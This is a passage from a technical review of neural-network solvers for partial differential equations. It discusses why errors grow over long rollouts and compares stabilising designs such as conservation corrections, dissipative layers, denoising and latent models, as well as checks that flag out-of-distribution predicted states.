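Alignment reduced the error by 15 to 32%, and by 10 to 27% in two other architectures. On the lower-viscosity flow, the dynamics term alone lowered the error from 0.1004 to 0.0887, while the state term alone lowered it only to 0.0961. The Jacobian's behavior at predicted states therefore seems to matter more here than the match between internal values.

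Unrolled training did worse than one-step training on both Navier–Stokes problems, the opposite of List and colleagues' general result. Li and colleagues don't report how many steps they unrolled or whether they used a curriculum. Unrolling too far or too early could explain the poor results, so the comparison is weak evidence that alignment is better than well-tuned unrolled training. The experiments also include no comparison with noise or the pushforward trick.

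With six-step rollouts, alignment made training take 2.7 times as long, but it adds no computation when the finished solver runs. On the shallow-water problem, its advantage grew with the length of the rollout. After 60 steps, the error was 0.0085 with alignment and 0.0517 without it. But Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each rollout length they tested, so this result does not show how alignment performs beyond the training horizon.

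## Solvers designed to stay stable

Training reduces error growth mainly at states like those in the training runs. A designer can also build a limit into the update itself, so that the limit holds for every input. Some limits keep the predicted values bounded, but keeping the error small or the long-run statistics right is much harder.

### Keeping totals and energy fixed

Many equations conserve a total. For example, heat moves along an insulated bar, but the total amount of heat stays the same. A trained network conserves such totals only approximately, and a small bias adds up over many steps. A climate emulator with six-hour steps needs about 14,600 steps to simulate ten years. If each step adds 0.001% to the mass of the air, the atmosphere ends up 16% too heavy.

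The repair is easy when the conserved quantity is a plain sum. If $S$ is the correct total and $N$ the number of grid points, the solver spreads the discrepancy evenly over the grid:

$$u_i^{\text{new}} = \hat u_i + \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(S - \sum_j \hat u_j\Bigr).$$

The total is then exact after every step, whatever the network predicted. For water in the atmosphere, $S$ has to change by evaporation minus rain. The climate emulator ACE2 explicitly conserves both dry-air mass and moisture, as Li, Ding and Li (2026) note in *CasEm*.

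But the correction fixes only the total of each conserved quantity. The positive and negative parts of a sine-shaped error cancel in that total, so the correction doesn't remove the error, which can still grow.

Energy is a stronger constraint because it is a sum of squares, so fixing it limits every value at once. If the true system keeps $\|u\|$ constant, the solver can rescale each prediction:

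$$u_{n+1} = \hat u_{n+1}\,\frac{\|u_n\|}{\|\hat u_{n+1}\|}.$$

Rescaling each predicted state to a constant size makes blow-up impossible, but it assumes that the system has no friction or forcing. In the heat equation, it would preserve bumps that should flatten out. Even where the assumption holds, rescaling only ensures that the predicted and true states have the same size, and the error can still be up to twice that size.

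### A wave that should not die out

Suppose the true solution is a sine wave of height 1 that moves along and keeps its shape. Take three solvers that all have a one-step error of exactly 0.01. One makes the wave 1% taller at each step, one makes it 1% lower, and one keeps the height but lets the wave fall behind by 0.01 radians, about 1/628 of a wavelength. These are their errors, relative to the height of the true wave:

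| Steps | 1% taller per step | 1% lower per step | 0.01 radians late per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 314 | 21.7 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| 628 | 516 | 0.998 | 0.003 |

The solver that lowers the wave is contracting, meaning it brings any two states closer together, here by 1% per step. The geometric bound on the total error therefore has an amplification factor of 0.99 and limits the error to $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$ for any number of steps. This bound is correct, but predicting zero everywhere also gives an error of 1. After 100 steps the wave has fallen to 37% of its height, and after 628 it has almost vanished.

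No other contracting solver can give a better guarantee. Swapping the wave's crests and troughs gives a second state, and the true dynamics keep the two states a distance 2 apart, measured in wave heights. A solver with a factor $a < 1$ leaves them at most $2a$ apart after one step, so its error on at least one of them is $1-a$ or more. The bound $\varepsilon/(1-a)$ is therefore never below 1.

A solver that contracts everywhere by a fixed factor cannot reproduce chaos, because all its rollouts converge to the same steady state. Such a solver suits systems whose true dynamics shrink the differences between states, such as heat flow in a bar with its ends held at fixed temperatures.

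The late solver preserves energy, but its error reaches the largest possible value after 314 steps, when its crests line up with the true troughs. Anyone who only needs the wave height would still choose it over the solver with an error of 0.96.

### Damping only what is too large

A dissipative system loses energy when it is far from its usual states, but it can do anything within a bounded region, including behave chaotically. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems* (2021) brought this idea to neural operators. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, turn it into a rule that the solver cannot break. They train a network together with an energy function

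$$V(u) = \sum_i q_i\,(u_i - m_i)^2\,\Delta x, \qquad q_i > 0,$$

where training chooses the weights $q_i$ and the centre $m$. After the network proposes a next state, a final layer enforces

$$V(u_{n+1}) \le \alpha \max\bigl(V(u_n),\, c\bigr),$$

with $\alpha$ slightly below one and $c$ marking the edge of the allowed region. If the proposal meets the condition, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise, an explicit formula moves the proposal to a point where the two sides are equal. The layer works with any network and is differentiable, so it can be part of the solver during training.

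Every rollout is guaranteed to stay bounded. With $\alpha = 0.99$, a rollout that starts at ten times the allowed energy enters the allowed region within 230 steps and never leaves it. The proof doesn't depend on the training data or the network's accuracy. The corresponding inequality in Massy and colleagues' model holds only on average.

In the wave example, the layer does nothing while the wave's energy is well inside the region, so it doesn't force the wave to die out. It also doesn't stop a network from slowly flattening the wave. If the region allows twice the true wave's energy, the predicted wave can also grow to 1.4 times the correct height, and if its crests are in the wrong place, its error can reach 2.4.

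A smaller region gives a tighter limit, but one that is too small would cut off rare states that do occur. *Learning Dissipative Chaotic Dynamics with Boundedness Guarantees* (2024), a forerunner of ECO, adds the region's volume to the training loss to keep it from becoming needlessly large, and tests the method on Lorenz 96 and a truncated Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Tang and colleagues extend the tests to turbulent flow at Reynolds numbers of 40 and 500 and report stable rollouts with realistic long-run statistics. The theorem covers only boundedness, so the statistics are an experimental finding.

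### Denoising during the rollout

A rollout can stay within bounds and still reach states that never occur in the real system. Pedersen, Zanna and Bruna (2025), in *Thermalizer*, pull such states back with a diffusion model. Their solver predicts the change over a step and adds a trace of random noise:

$$\hat u_{n+1} = \hat u_n + F(\hat u_n) + 10^{-5} \times \text{noise}.$$

They train it on four-step rollouts with full gradients. Separately, they train the diffusion model on individual true states, with no information about their order in time. Given a noisy state $y$ and a noise level $\sigma$, it estimates

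$$D(y,\sigma) = \text{average of all true states } x \text{ for which } x + \sigma \times \text{noise} = y,$$

weighted by how likely each one is. During a rollout, the method treats the accumulated error as if it were noise and applies a few steps of weak denoising. PDE-Refiner also denoises its predictions, but its network sees the previous state, whereas Thermalizer's diffusion model sees only the current one. A user can therefore add it to an existing solver without retraining the solver.

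The method assumes that the system has a single long-run distribution that does not change with time. A turbulent flow under steady forcing fits this description, but a cooling bar does not.

Pedersen and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to explain why denoising is needed. Averaged over true trajectories, the divergence between the true and predicted trajectories grows in proportion to the number of steps, at a rate set by the one-step test error. If the average is taken over the solver's own trajectories instead, the rate depends on the solver's error at states it produced itself, and that error can be much larger. By this argument, denoising should keep the rate near the test error, though the trajectories would still separate.

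On two turbulent systems, denoising kept rollouts stable about ten times longer with little extra computation, and some ran for 100,000 steps. This is good evidence of stability, but there is no proof that the method keeps values bounded for every input.

Like training on recorded targets, denoising can remove only errors that make a state look unusual. In the wave example, if the training data contain waves of height 1 at every position, denoising would correct the solver that lets the wave die out but not the one that runs late, because a late wave still looks like the training data.

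### Steering the full state with a model of its totals

CasEm, short for Cascaded Emulation, adds a second model that predicts only a few large-scale quantities, such as regional averages. Let $H$ be the operation that computes these quantities from a full state. The method starts from $\hat z_0 = Hu_0$ and repeats

$$\hat z_{n+1} = g(\hat z_n), \qquad \hat u_{n+1} = C\bigl(f(\hat u_n),\, \hat z_{n+1}\bigr).$$

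The small model $g$ steps the totals forward. The ordinary solver $f$ predicts a full state, and the correction $C$ adjusts that state to match the predicted totals. The full state never feeds back into the totals, so its errors cannot affect them. Unlike a conservation rule, this works for totals that change over time, provided that $g$ can predict them without using the fine detail.

For the heat equation, the small model can predict the totals exactly, because each wave evolves on its own. In most systems the totals also depend on smaller scales, and including more of those scales can make predictions worse. Li and colleagues tested this on the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a population that grows and spreads. Raising the highest wavenumber in the small model from 16 to 32 made the full-state predictions worse. The same change helped when the totals were known perfectly, so the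 small model must have predicted the extra waves too poorly.

They also prove a bound on the error over a finite rollout. With $E$ for the squared error added up over all steps,

$$\frac{E_{\text{CasEm}}}{E_{\text{base}}} \le \Bigl[\sqrt{1-\rho\gamma} + B\sqrt{\rho q}\Bigr]^2 + \rho q .$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the original solver's error that lies in the totals, and $q$ is the small model's squared error in those totals divided by the original solver's. The number $\gamma$ measures how much the full error falls, per unit of error in the totals, when the totals are exactly right, and $B$ measures how sensitive the corrected rollout is to errors in the totals.

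For example, with $\rho = 0.8$, $\gamma = 1$, $q = 0.05$ and $B = 1$, the squared error is at most 46% of the original. With $B = 10$, the bound rises to six times the original. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only when the rollout is not too sensitive, and evaluating it requires true trajectories. This makes it more useful to developers for choosing the totals than to users for checking whether a new rollout is right.

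In the main experiment, a ten-year climate simulation, Li and colleagues used two published emulators without changing them: ACE, which gives one forecast per starting state, and Spherical DYffusion, which gives a range of possible forecasts. The data came from 11 ten-year runs of a conventional atmosphere model, with 34 fields saved every six hours. The small model predicts the average amount of water in each cell of a coarse 12 by 24 grid, at eight heights. It combines a fitted seasonal cycle and trend with a simple linear forecast of slow departures from them.

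| Emulator and error measure | Without CasEm | With CasEm | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, ten-year averages | 0.158 | 0.053 | 66.6% |
| ACE, state at each time | 0.941 | 0.791 | 15.9% |
| Spherical DYffusion, ten-year averages | 0.079 | 0.042 | 46.3% |
| Spherical DYffusion, state at each time | 0.816 | 0.793 | 2.8% |

CasEm greatly improved the simulated average climate but hardly improved the simulated weather at a given time, which nobody can predict years ahead. It added under 3% to the computing time. It also improved some variations around the average. Over South Asia in summer, the slow swings in atmospheric water passed a high threshold 5% of the time in the reference run, 31% of the time in Spherical DYffusion and 6% with CasEm.

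The correction improved all 25 random runs of Spherical DYffusion. However, the main comparison uses a single reference trajectory, and the ten other trajectories on which the method also worked were part of the training data. The fitted seasonal cycle and trend also keep the emulator close to the climate of the training runs, so the correction could push a simulation of a much warmer world in the wrong direction.

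CasEm lowered one solver's average error after 1,000 steps from 4.98 to 1.72 on the barotropic vorticity equation, a simplified model of atmospheric flow. The remaining error is still far too big for a forecast.

### Rolling forward in a latent space

A solver can also run the whole rollout in a latent space. An encoder maps the initial state to a latent state $z$, a trained transition model advances $z$ step by step, and a decoder converts $z$ back into a physical field whenever the user wants one. The solver never feeds the decoded fields back into the network.

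The Variational Autoencoding Markov Operator (VAMO), the model in *Stable by Construction*, uses

$$z_{n+1} = z_n + G(z_n), \qquad \hat u_n = \text{decoder}(z_n),$$

where $G$ is an FNO. During training, the encoder produces a small cloud of possible latent states instead of a single one, so the transition learns to cope with slightly wrong inputs. A further term in the loss, a KL divergence, makes the predicted latent state match the encoding of the true next state. The finished solver runs without noise.

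Despite the paper's title, the design does not guarantee stability. Its error bound levels off only if the transition's amplification factor is below one, and the design does not enforce that. Enforcing it would wrongly damp the neutral wave, whose amplitude should stay constant.

The experiments show how much depends on the training. These are average relative errors for fluid flows with random forcing, over rollouts 2.5 to 5 times as long as the training horizon:

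| Viscosity | FNO | FNO trained with noise | Plain latent model | VAMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.145 | 0.038 | 22.3 | 0.020 |
| 0.0001 | 0.407 | 0.299 | 2.69 | 0.040 |
| 0.00001 | 0.299 | 0.409 | 0.599 | 0.084 |

The plain latent model, which has nearly the same architecture as VAMO but no clouds and no KL term, did worse than the ordinary FNO in all three cases. Moving the rollout into a latent space is therefore not enough to stabilise it. At a viscosity of 0.0001, removing only the KL term from VAMO raised the error from 0.040 to 7.0, while removing only the encoder's noise raised it to 0.137.

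The KL term may matter so much because, without it, the loss requires only that a predicted latent state decode to the right field. Different latent states can decode to almost the same field, so the predicted one may be unlike any that the encoder produces. The next step then starts from an unfamiliar input, a distribution shift in the latent space, even though the decoded field looks right.

*Stable Long-Horizon PDE Forecasting via Latent Structured Spectral Propagators* (Lu, Yuan and Shi, 2026) puts more structure into the transition. Its model evolves a limited set of latent waves, mainly with trained matrices, and adds a small nonlinear correction. A penalty pushes these matrices towards being normal, which discourages the temporary growth that non-normal matrices can cause, but it does not discourage steady growth. A matrix that multiplies everything by 1.05 is normal and incurs no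 penalty, yet it magnifies an error by a factor of 131 in 100 steps. The penalty therefore guarantees neither bounded values nor bounded errors. The paper reports errors up to 48.9% lower than those of the best competing models.

### Inertial manifolds

Latent models have a stronger theoretical basis in dissipative systems that have an inertial manifold, a smooth surface of finite dimension within the space of all states. Every trajectory approaches this surface exponentially fast, and one that starts on it stays on it. A few numbers can then describe the long-run behavior of the whole field.

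Xie and Rowley (2026), in *Inertial Manifold Neural Operator for Dissipative Time-Dependent Partial Differential Equations*, build a solver around this picture. It splits each state into a part on a learned surface, described by 32 numbers $h$, and a remainder $r$:

$$h_{n+1} = h_n + \Delta t\,f(h_n), \qquad r_{n+1} = R(r_n, h_{n+1}), \qquad \hat u_{n+1} = \text{decoder}(h_{n+1}) + r_{n+1}.$$

Such a solver can provably match one step of the true dynamics as closely as desired on a compact set of states. The proof assumes that the system has an inertial manifold that attracts states fast enough, and that the matching point on the manifold varies continuously with the state. The proof does not cover rollouts. The remainder $r$ dies out in the true system, but the architecture does not force it to shrink.

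They trained and tested on rollouts of the same length, 40 steps in these examples:

| Problem | FNO | Recurrent operator | Inertial-manifold operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, viscosity 0.01 | 67.4% | 1.8% | 0.85% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, not chaotic | 87.7% | 2.2% | 0.84% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, chaotic | 94.2% | 14.0% | 35.6% |

The FNO did badly because its training became unstable over 40 steps. Over 20 steps, its error on the chaotic problem was 1.7%, compared with 3.0% for the inertial-manifold operator. The inertial-manifold operator therefore works well when solutions settle quickly, but is less accurate than simpler networks when they do not. Xie and Rowley suggest that in chaotic systems, the additional error from approximating the motion on the surface builds up during the rollout.

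It is also unclear how much the learned surface contributes. The figures above come from a version in which the loss does not require the surface part to resemble the solution. When Xie and Rowley added that requirement, the error was higher in all 12 of their tests on Burgers-type and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations.

### Does an autoregression-free solver avoid error growth?

Zhang and colleagues call their latent solver autoregression-free because it never feeds a predicted physical field back into the network. It does feed back the latent state:

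$$\hat z_{n+1} = \hat z_n + \Delta t\, v(\hat z_n).$$

Training fits $v$, the learned rate of change in latent space, to the rate at which the encoded true states change, and adds a loss on short rollouts. If $v$ stretches differences between latent states by at most a factor $L$, an early latent error grows by at most a factor of $(1+\Delta t\,L)^n$ after $n$ steps. Decoding can amplify this error further, and the encoder and decoder add their own errors.

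They contrast this with a factor $L_F^n$ for a solver that steps through physical fields. But the difference comes from the form of the update, not from the latent space, because the Euler models of Ainslie and colleagues also step through physical fields and have a factor of the same form as the latent solver's. The latent rollout does avoid the error of decoding and re-encoding the state at every step.

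A change of coordinates cannot remove lasting error growth. If the encoder loses no information, an accurate latent model of a chaotic system has the same Lyapunov exponents as the system itself. Temporary growth can disappear from the latent space, but decoding brings it back. In the earlier example, each step multiplies the error by the matrix with rows (0.9, 4) and (0, 0.5). In coordinates along the eigenvectors, the two parts of the error shrink by factors of 0.9 and 0.5. But a physical error of size 1 in the second component becomes a latent error with parts 10 and 1. Decoding it after three steps gives 6.0 in the first component, the same as in the original coordinates.

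A latent space can still help if it leaves out patterns that the true dynamics quickly erase, because errors in those patterns then cannot accumulate. It may also make the one-step map easier to learn.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the form of the update also affects the error. On a two-dimensional flow, the full method had an error of 0.0016 after 20 steps, compared with 0.0145 for a version that made ordinary discrete jumps in the latent space. After 80 steps of Burgers' equation, the errors were 0.016 and 0.051, respectively. The Burgers test is probably easy, because the ratio of absolute to relative error implies field values of only about 0.00001, too small for waves to steepen noticeably.

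After 100 steps, the method's errors were 50 to 85% lower than those of the best standard competitor. It was slower, taking 0.82 seconds for a 100-step rollout of the two-dimensional flow, compared with 0.17 for an FNO. Its accuracy advantage was smallest on the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, where its relative error in the main accuracy comparison was 0.98%, almost the same as the FNO's 0.99%. However, it reproduced the slopes of the solution about four times more accurately.

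## Checking whether a predicted state resembles the training data

None of these designs guarantees an accurate rollout, so the user still has to decide whether to feed a predicted state back into the network. The user cannot compare it with the true state, but can often compare it with the training data. A similarity check tests whether the predicted state is close enough to those data to be a valid input.

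### A model restarted at time 5

The restart test of Negrini and colleagues depended on such a judgement. Their model learned 52 types of equation over times 0 to 5, then started again from its own state at time 5. They report results only for the five equations whose state at that time resembled the training initial conditions. For each one, they averaged the error over 70 choices of coefficients and initial condition:

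| Equation | Relative error, times 5 to 10 |
|---|---|
| Conservation law with cubic flux | 7.94% |
| Heat | 8.65% |
| Diffusion-reaction | 9.08% |
| Conservation law with sine flux | 12.9% |
| Advection | 29.3% |

A conservation law describes a quantity that moves without appearing or disappearing, and the flux is the rate at which it flows past a point.

Negrini and colleagues tested coefficients that varied by 30%, three times the range used in training. The average error over times 0 to 5 rose only from 1.85% to 5.82% for the group of equations that includes heat, advection and diffusion-reaction, and from 1.41% to 6.66% for conservation laws. Restarting from a state that resembles the training data seems to have reduced accuracy more than this substantial change to the equation did, although the group averages include many equations that the restart test left out.

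The results show that a restart can give a usable prediction when the state looks similar to the training data. They cannot show that the similarity was the reason, because there were no restarts from dissimilar states. They also don't show how often restarts would fail across all 52 equations. Because the model restarted only from its own predictions, the errors combine the effect of a slightly wrong starting state with any extra inaccuracy on that kind of input. A restart from the true state at time 5 would isolate the extra inaccuracy.

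Negrini and colleagues selected whole types of equation and did not define "similar" numerically, but a user has to judge a single predicted state. Resemblance is also a matter of degree. In their heat equation ($c = 0.003$, on a domain of length 2), the longest wave keeps 86% of its height until time 5, but a wave a quarter as long keeps only 9%. By time 50, after ten windows, the longest wave has 23% of its original height and a wave half as long has 0.3%. The predicted state can therefore pass a similarity check at the first restart and fail at a later one.

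### Ways to measure resemblance

Neural operators tend to become less accurate as their inputs move away from the training data. *From Theory to Application* (2025) tested three of them on two sets of inputs that differed from the training data, one more than the other. On the set that differed more, all three operators had errors above 100% on one problem and above 50% on the other two problems.

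The most direct measure is the distance to the nearest training state,

$$d(\hat u) = \min_i \|\hat u - u_i\|.$$

A check based on distance from the training data can reject valid states. A sine wave shifted by half a wavelength is far from the original even though its shape is the same, so a wave that has only moved will be far from the training data unless they contain waves at many positions. The check can also accept bad states, because a 0.1% ripple hardly changes the distance but can dominate the higher derivatives.

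The Mahalanobis distance takes account of which values normally occur together:

$$D(\hat u) = \sqrt{(\hat u - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\hat u - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training states and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. Suppose that two quantities each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The states (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) contain equally ordinary values, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 6.7.

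For a flow with 49,152 numbers per state, $\Sigma$ would have more than a billion distinct entries, so the user has to compress the state first. One way is to describe it by the strengths of a limited number of dominant patterns. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this for the flow past a cylinder in *Divergence-aware adaptive prediction framework for accelerating CFD simulations of unsteady flows*. Another way is to measure distance in a feature space, which consists of the internal values of a trained network. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) follows an input's path through such a space and averages the path's distance to the nearest point at which training inputs settle. This average separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but the work concerns neural networks in general rather than neural solvers.

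An energy spectrum is better at detecting unfamiliar fine structure. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, trained a model on Poisson's equation, which gives, for example, the steady temperature produced by a pattern of heat sources. The training inputs contained waves only up to wavenumber 12. On test inputs with waves up to 28, the error had a correlation of 0.94 with the strength of the waves outside the training range, but only 0.31 with a measure based on the waves inside it. In another test, the average wavenumber inside the range had almost no correlation with the error. A spectral check should therefore measure the energy at wavenumbers that are nearly empty in the training data, instead of averaging over the whole spectrum.

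Dong and Cheng also propose a score that had a correlation of 1.000 with the error when all the waves were inside the training range. The score compares the model's response to each wave with the exact response, so inside the training range it is the true error written in another way. The exact response is known for Poisson's equation, but a user would have no such formula for a turbulent flow. Their problem also has no time steps, so these results concern single predictions.

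Two simpler checks are whether the values are physically possible and whether conserved quantities stay constant. A negative density is certainly wrong, and so is a total that has changed by 5% when the equation conserves it. A state can pass both checks and still be wrong. For example, a solver that resets the total after every step will always pass the second check.

### Setting a threshold

To interpret a distance of 2.3, the user needs to know what distances accurate rollouts usually have. The user can run the network from held-out starting states for which a trusted solver has already computed the solution, so that each rollout has a distance and a known error. The user then chooses a distance threshold that rejects most of the inaccurate rollouts and measures how well it works on other held-out rollouts.

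The scores used to set the threshold should come from the network's own rollouts, because even harmless predictions can differ detectably from true states. The threshold should also apply to a whole rollout. If a check wrongly rejects 1% of good states, and its mistakes at different steps are independent, it will raise a false alarm in 63% of good 100-step rollouts. Setting the threshold from the largest score in each calibration rollout avoids this problem. The calibration rollouts must be as long as the ones the user plans to run, which requires some reference solutions beyond the training horizon.

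In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) tested such a threshold on rollouts of 279 steps. Their network imitates a simulator of severe accidents in a nuclear power plant, and its state is ten numbers, including pressures, temperatures and water levels. Their similarity score is the Mahalanobis distance averaged over all the predicted states. They counted a rollout as a failure if its squared error was larger than that of predicting each variable's average over time.

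They split 1,100 held-out accidents into two halves and used one half to set the threshold so that the check accepted 40% of that half's rollouts. On the other half, the check accepted 202 of 550 rollouts and sent the rest to the full simulator. All 18 failures were among the rejected rollouts. A random choice of 202 would have included six or seven of them. The check also accepted no failures for three other versions of the network trained from different random starting weights.

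None of the 202 accepted rollouts failed, so the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.5%. That limit is somewhat optimistic because Jeong and colleagues chose the 40% level after comparing several rules on the same accidents. The low failure rate also requires running the full simulator on 63% of the cases.

The check was much worse at detecting errors that matter to an engineer. Averaged over the four versions of the network, 8.8% of accepted rollouts exceeded at least one error limit for the reactor core's exit temperature, for example by getting the peak wrong by more than 100 degrees. Without the check, 21.3% of the main version's rollouts did. The similarity score ranked these violations only slightly better than chance. A threshold that works for one definition of failure therefore has to be retested for another.

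A simple range check did not identify the rollouts with large errors. Jeong and colleagues counted how often a predicted value fell outside the middle 98% of the training values for that variable. Rollouts with more such values had slightly smaller errors, with a rank correlation of −0.15. For an earlier version of the network, the same count on the true trajectories had a correlation of 0.57 with the error. One possible explanation is that the network makes its largest errors when it fails to predict extreme values, so its wrong predictions stay within the normal range.

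The averaged score is available only at the end of a rollout, and averaging can hide a short excursion. A user can use the score to decide whether to accept a finished simulation, but would need a new threshold to decide whether to take the next step.

A user can also convert distance into an estimated error. *Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions* (2026) fits a formula that estimates the error partly from the distance to the nearest training input and the distance outside the range of all training inputs. It then adjusts the formula on separate calibration data and accepts a prediction only if the estimated error is within tolerance. This does not guarantee a limit on the error for any single input. *GeoQ* (2026) also estimates the error at each input, and adds a score for how closely the input resembles the calibration data. A low score means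 the error estimate may be unreliable.

### Judging the input and the prediction together

The measures so far apply to a single state. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) instead assess an input $x$ together with the network's prediction $\hat y$. They train a diffusion model on pairs of true inputs and outputs and use it to estimate the likelihood $p(x, \hat y)$. A low value means that the input is unusual or that the prediction is an unusual continuation of it.

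The threshold was the median log-likelihood of 32 training examples minus 1.5 standard deviations. An error counted as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the errors on those examples. The check agreed with this definition for 86% of test samples on the wave equation, 95% on a mixture of fluid flows and 96% in a humidity forecast.

Resemblance to the training data is a poor guide to accuracy when the network has not learned those data well. On the mixture of flows, the likelihood of the input alone agreed with the accuracy of the prediction in only 40% of cases, which is worse than chance. One family of flows was part of the training data and had the most familiar inputs of all, but the network predicted it badly because 18,000 training trajectories were too few for such complicated flows.

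However, the 95% figure probably overstates the method's performance. Raonić and colleagues left that family out when they set the threshold because they already knew its errors were large. A user who set the threshold using a random sample of all the training data might have accepted more of those flows.

They also varied the threshold on the wave equation. These are shares of all test samples:

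| Threshold, in standard deviations below the median | Accepted despite a large error | Rejected despite a small error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.9% | 15.4% |
| 1.5 | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.9% | 6.6% |

The strictest of the three thresholds had the lowest overall accuracy, 82.7%, but a user who worries more about undetected failures than extra solver runs would still prefer it.

For the fluid flows, Raonić and colleagues used rollouts of seven steps. Their network can also predict the final state in one call, so their score averages the likelihoods of the rollout and the direct prediction. When the score used only the rollout's likelihood, the check accepted some predictions with errors above 20% in one experiment. Most neural solvers work at a single fixed time step, so they cannot make the direct prediction. The check takes between 0.02 and 0.2 seconds per sample, which could be longer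 than the solver takes to compute the step being checked.

### Familiar states that are wrong

If the training data for advection contain profiles at every position, the true state at time 5 resembles them as closely as any initial condition does, yet advection had the largest error in Negrini and colleagues' restarts. A slightly misplaced sharp edge is enough to explain this. Moving a square pulse by a fraction $s$ of its width gives a relative error of $\sqrt{2s}$, so a shift of 4.3% produces an error of 29%. For a pulse that fills half of their 128-point grid, that shift is less than three grid points.

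If a predicted wave has the right shape but is slightly out of position, no check on that state alone can detect the error, because the same state would be correct at a slightly different time. A check that compares the prediction with its input can detect a wave that moves much too far in one step. But it can miss a wave that falls behind by 0.01 radians per step, because each step adds an error of only 1% of the wave's height, which may be no larger than the network's usual one-step error.

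A very small distance can also be a sign of error. The Mahalanobis distance is zero for the average training state, so a rollout that settles into a steady average flow, as one of the Munich group's networks did, would score zero, the best possible value. The average of $D^2$ over the training states equals the number of variables. With ten variables, a typical distance is therefore about 3. Jeong and colleagues used a threshold of 2.25, so their check accepts rollouts that stay closer to the average than training states typically do. To detect smoothing or collapse, a user also needs a lower limit on the distance or a minimum energy in the short waves.

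### Restarting the clock

A restart can also go wrong because it resets the time to zero. This is harmless for the five equations in the restart test, since none of them changes with time. However, all five single-variable ordinary differential equations in Negrini and colleagues' training set contain $t$ explicitly. One of them is

$$u' = a e^{-t} + b, \qquad u(t) = u(0) + a\,(1 - e^{-t}) + bt .$$

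Between times 5 and 10, the exponential term really adds $a(e^{-5} - e^{-10})$, or about $0.007a$. A model that starts from the correct $u(5)$ but sets its clock to zero adds $a(1 - e^{-5})$, or about $0.993a$. The difference is

$$a\,(1 - e^{-5})^2 \approx 0.99a .$$

Even a perfect model makes this error, and each further restart adds about $a$ to it. With $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and $u(0) = 0$, the true value at time 10 is about 21. The relative error is therefore only about 5%, which is easy to mistake for ordinary inaccuracy.

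Another equation in the set, $u' = a \sin(2\pi t)\,u$, repeats every time unit, so resetting the clock to zero at time 5 does no harm. If the clock were reset at time 5.5 instead, the solution for $a = 1$ would rise to 1.89 times its initial value by time 6, when it should have returned to that initial value.

If the equation is corrected instead of the clock, the corrected equation is itself an out-of-distribution input. Replacing $t$ by $t + 5$ in the first equation turns the coefficient $a$ into $ae^{-5}$, which is 0.0067 for $a = 1$, but the training data contain only values of $a$ between 0.9 and 1.1.

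*Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (Ballini, Gambarini and colleagues, 2026) restricts its analysis to equations without explicit time "without loss of generality". The usual justification is that time can be added to the state as a variable with a rate of change of 1. Adding time to the state also fixes the similarity check. If every training example starts at time 0, the pair $(u, 5)$ is unlike the training data even when $u$ alone resembles it.

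*RIGNO* (Mousavi, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives its network the starting time and the length of the prediction as separate inputs. The network is trained on every pair of an earlier and a later frame, so a trajectory of 11 frames provides 55 pairs instead of the 10 that begin at time 0. It therefore learns to start from later states and at later times, but only up to the training horizon. If training covers times up to 5, a starting time of 7 is still outside the training data. Periodic forcing is easier to handle because the time input can repeat. For example, a weather model that receives the date as input gets the same range of dates every year.

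### Similar or dissimilar, shrinking or growing

Whether a state is familiar and whether existing errors will shrink or grow are separate properties, and all four combinations occur:

| State | Existing errors | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Shrink | A warm bar at time 5, with bumps like those in the training data | The network should be accurate, and old errors fade |
| Similar | Grow | A realistic state of the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation | Each step is accurate, but the rollout leaves the true trajectory |
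| Dissimilar | Shrink | A smooth bar with a faint zigzag, and a network that has learned to damp it | The rollout can recover |
| Dissimilar | Grow | McCabe and colleagues' FNO, once short waves had corrupted its state | The rollout fails quickly |

In the chaotic example, the equation has a Lyapunov exponent of 0.088, so an error of 1% grows to 50% in about 44 time units, and every state along the way can still pass a similarity check. The error bound of Ballini and colleagues contains the same kind of exponential factor, $e^{LT}$, as the bounds for other solvers that learn a rate of change. With $L = 1$, this factor rises from 148 at time 5 to about 22,000 at time 10, however closely the states resemble the training data. Under advection, existing errors neither shrink nor grow.

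When a predicted state does not resemble the training data, the user cannot rely on a growth rate measured at training states. The physics may damp the zigzag in the bar, but a network trained without zigzags might amplify it. The user has to measure how the network responds at the predicted state.

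## Checking for growing error during a rollout, and what to do when it is found

A user who knows the governing equation can check every step of a rollout without the true solution. The check uses the PDE residual, the amount by which the predicted states fail to satisfy the equation. If the equation is $\partial u/\partial t = D(u)$, the residual of one step is

$$r_n = \frac{\hat u_{n+1} - \hat u_n}{\Delta t} - D(\hat u_n).$$

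For the heat equation, $D(u)$ is $c$ times the second derivative of $u$. The residual then measures the difference between the temperature change the network predicted and the change the equation gives for the same input.

The residual multiplied by $\Delta t$ is approximately the one-step error, which is the error the network adds when it advances from the predicted state $\hat u_n$. It does not include the error already in $\hat u_n$, so a rollout that went wrong 50 steps ago can have a residual of zero now.

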